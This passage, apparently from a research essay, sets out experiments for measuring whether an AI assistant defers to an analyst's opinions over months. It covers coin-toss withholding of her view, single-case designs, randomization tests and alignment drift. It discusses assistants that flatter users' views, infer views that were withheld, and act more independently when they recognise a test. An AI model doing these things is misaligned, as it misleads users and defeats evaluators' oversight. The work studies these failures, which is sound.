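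Her opinion also deserves some weight, so how much of her direct effect is deference depends on her track record. If she is right 60% of the time on such questions and knows something that isn't in the file, her opinion should count for 0.41 in log-odds, and the other 0.39 of her direct effect is deference. If she is right 75% of the time, it should count for 1.10, and the assistant is giving it too little weight.

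Random variation between runs also adds error to these estimates. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, twenty runs of each version give standard errors of about 0.08 for the effect of her stance, 0.14 for the remainder and 0.16 for the effect of the evidence.

### Withholding her view at random

The analyst can run another test during ordinary work, without editing anything. For each new question of judgement, she writes her view in a private note and prepares her message to the assistant, including any evidence. She tosses a coin only after doing both. If it lands heads, she adds her view to the message. Otherwise she leaves it out. She later counts how often the assistant's answer matched her note in each group.

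The user tosses a coin to decide whether to reveal her view, so that she doesn't reveal it mainly on questions where she feels sure or where the evidence is strongest. She has to prepare the evidence before the toss, because otherwise she might argue harder when she was also going to state an opinion.

Suppose the assistant agrees with her 85% of the time when she reveals her view and 55% when she doesn't. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she needs this many questions in each half:

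$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 36,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar p$ is their average. Seventy-two questions over six months is about three a week. A smaller effect takes much longer to find, as 85% against 70% would need about 121 questions in each half.

Researchers who study single patients have long used similar designs. Instead of randomly assigning people to treatments, as a trial with many people does, a single-case experiment randomly assigns treatments to one person's measurement occasions (Tanious and Onghena, 2019, *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research*). Treatments that act quickly can alternate in a completely random order, such as the sequence ABBABAB in *A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions*.

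The same researchers analyse the results with a randomization test. The analyst would keep all the answers as they are, shuffle the labels "revealed" and "withheld" thousands of times, and count how often the shuffled labels gave a gap at least as large as the one she observed. The test doesn't require the answers to follow any particular distribution.

Thirty-six questions are probably too few, because the formula treats them as independent. Ten questions about the same wage rise give less information than ten about different subjects. Bouwmeester and Jongerling (2020) simulated a related design in *Power of a randomization test* and found that the correlation between successive measurements strongly affected the chance of detecting an effect.

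A more serious objection is that the assistant can infer a view she withholds. In Jain and colleagues' study, two weeks of mostly everyday questions were often enough for a model to describe a student's politics. After months of revealed opinions, the assistant will often be able to predict what she thinks. If it defers to the views it predicts, agreement will be high in both halves, and the difference between them will show only the effect of stating her opinion.

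To find out how well the assistant can infer her withheld views, the colleague can ask a copy with her history to guess her view on each withheld question, and ask a fresh instance to do the same. The fresh instance shows how many guesses would be right simply because her view is common. If the copy with her history does no better, the withholding worked, but if it does much better, the measured gap is probably too small. Questions on unfamiliar subjects would give cleaner results.

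Medicine has the same problem when one treatment is still working as the next begins. Researchers call this carryover and often add a washout period to let the effect fade. In an experiment Daza describes, two researchers studied how short sleep affected their own blood sugar and followed each short night with two nights of recovery. An assistant with memory has no such recovery period. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, show that a simple difference between averages is a sound estimate if each result depends only on the current treatment, the person's fixed traits and independent random variation. If there is carryover or a trend over time, the analysis has to model it explicitly.

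The analyst should therefore plot agreement on the withheld questions month by month. If agreement rises, the assistant may be getting better at guessing her views, or she may be gradually adopting its views.

No one appears to have tried this kind of random withholding in a real collaboration. Unlike a replay, it can capture indirect influence, such as when the assistant searches for different studies because it knows the council member's opinion. It also helps her right away, because the assistant's agreement is better evidence of an independent view when her opinion was withheld, at least if the assistant couldn't guess it.

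### Measuring whether she moved

Comparing the analyst's January and June forecasts shows whether she changed but not why. Doctors have a similar problem when they simply try a treatment and see whether the patient improves. Piccininni and colleagues note that such trials can mislead because of placebo effects, patients' desire to please and the natural course of the disease.

The usual remedy is to start and stop the treatment several times. Tanious and Onghena describe a 35-year-old woman with a brain injury who alternated between standard occupational therapy and a new kind, with two phases of each and 24 daily measurements in total. The phases could be arranged in 455 ways with at least three measurements in each, and the arrangement used gave the largest difference between the two therapies. If that arrangement had been picked at random beforehand, the probability of this result would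 be 1/455, or about 0.002, if the new therapy had no effect.

Her scores also show why this design would work poorly for the analyst. Her average rose from 30% to 64% when the new therapy began and fell only to 54% when it stopped, probably because she had kept much of what she had learned. Similarly, taking the assistant away for a month wouldn't restore the analyst's January opinion, because any persuasive arguments the analyst had read would still influence her.

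Daza describes a design for effects that don't reverse, in which several participants start treatment at different times. The analyst could use several topics instead of several people. Suppose she will work on the minimum wage, parking charges and library hours. She records a forecast on each topic every week. For each topic, she randomly picks one of six weeks as the first in which she may discuss it with the assistant. If each forecast moves towards the assistant's January view only after that topic's starting week, general news is an unlikely explanation. There are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 schedules, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/216, or about 0.005. With one topic it would be 1/6, which is too large to count as significant.

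Tanious and Onghena report a minimum standard of three measurements per phase and recommend five, so the first possible starting week should be the fourth, or preferably the sixth. Persuasion may take weeks to show. *Testing delayed, gradual, and temporary treatment effects in randomized single-case experiments* describes how to test for such effects, provided the researcher specifies the expected pattern.

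The analyst should choose her method of analysis in January. In the sleep experiment, the researchers first found that short nights raised blood sugar slightly (p = 0.023). After they revised their statistical model, the effect was no longer detectable (p = 0.66). With one person and a few dozen measurements, an analyst can easily find some method that gives the expected answer.

### Recognised tests, upgrades and questions of value

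A model may recognise a test and behave more independently than usual. A request for a probability between 0 and 1 at the end of a six-month conversation about drafts would look like a test. Ordinary tasks are harder to recognise. The colleague can ask for the memo's paragraph on employment, or for the five most relevant of twenty studies. Someone who doesn't know which version produced the reply then rates how strongly it supports the forecast. Tasks may also reveal more, since every model had a higher Pander Score on tasks than in conversation. Random withholding is the hardest test to recognise because the analyst's messages are real requests.

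An upgrade halfway through is harder to handle. On the day of the change, the colleague should put the January questions to a fresh instance of the new model and, while the old one is still available, replay the same log with both. She can also replace the coin with shuffled sets of four cards, two marked "reveal" and two marked "withhold". Each model version then gets nearly equal numbers of each, so she can compare the two conditions within a version. All other replays should use one fixed version.

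There is no agreed correct answer to whether the city should accept some job losses in return for higher pay, but the counterfactual comparison and Fang and colleagues' measure of changes in reasoning both work without one. It is harder to say how much her moral opinion should count as evidence. A reader who gives it no weight will count the whole gap as deference, while one who gives a thoughtful person's moral judgement some weight will count less. On these questions it is better to report the size of the gap and let readers decide how much of it is deference.

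The wording also has to make clear whose values should count. A question such as "What are the strongest considerations on each side?" should get much the same answer whether the analyst or her opponent asks it.

### Starting with one pair

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction*, the conceptual framework from May 2026, proposes studying drift in stages. Researchers would begin with one user and one system, because other influences in groups would obscure the process. They would then give one user several systems, to see whether comparing answers slows the drift or whether the user gradually settles on a favourite. Studies of many users with many systems would come last.

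This order makes sense for deference too, because a researcher who hasn't worked out how to edit one log won't gain much from having a thousand. But one pair can't show how common a problem is. Likewise, Piccininni and colleagues note that one patient's results may not apply to anyone else, and that researchers can combine a series of single-patient trials.

The framework also makes predictions that the protocol could test. It describes drift as the system's replies depending less and less on the user's current message and more on their shared history. At an advanced stage, corrections stop working and even reinforce the pattern they were meant to change. Drift can slow but can't reverse unless someone clears the history or ends the interaction.

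To test this, the colleague could cut the log at the end of each month and add the same sound correction to every copy. By June the assistant may have good reason to be surer of its forecast, so a smaller change in percentage points would prove nothing. In log-odds, however, a correction that adds the same new information should move a consistent reasoner by the same amount every month. If the framework is right, the assistant's movement should shrink each month and might eventually reverse, while a fresh instance given the evidence file should respond normally.

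The claim that drift can't go backwards seems too strong. The framework's reason is that uncorrected text stays in the history, where the model can still read it. But that text may lose its influence. In the delusion logs, the estimated effect of a message faded within a few turns. A memory system that rewrites its notes may also drop the old text.

Drift in this sense is also different from deference. In the framework's main example, a tired user keeps refusing to write a report, and the assistant keeps pressing because it has inferred from earlier conversations how much the job matters. A test that counts only agreement would classify this assistant as independent, although it is ignoring what the user says. The unexplained change of mind can distinguish drift from deference. If the assistant follows the analyst to her new view, it depends on what she says now. If it keeps to the old view,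 the replays can show whether it depends on the evidence, on what she used to say, or on what it wrote itself.
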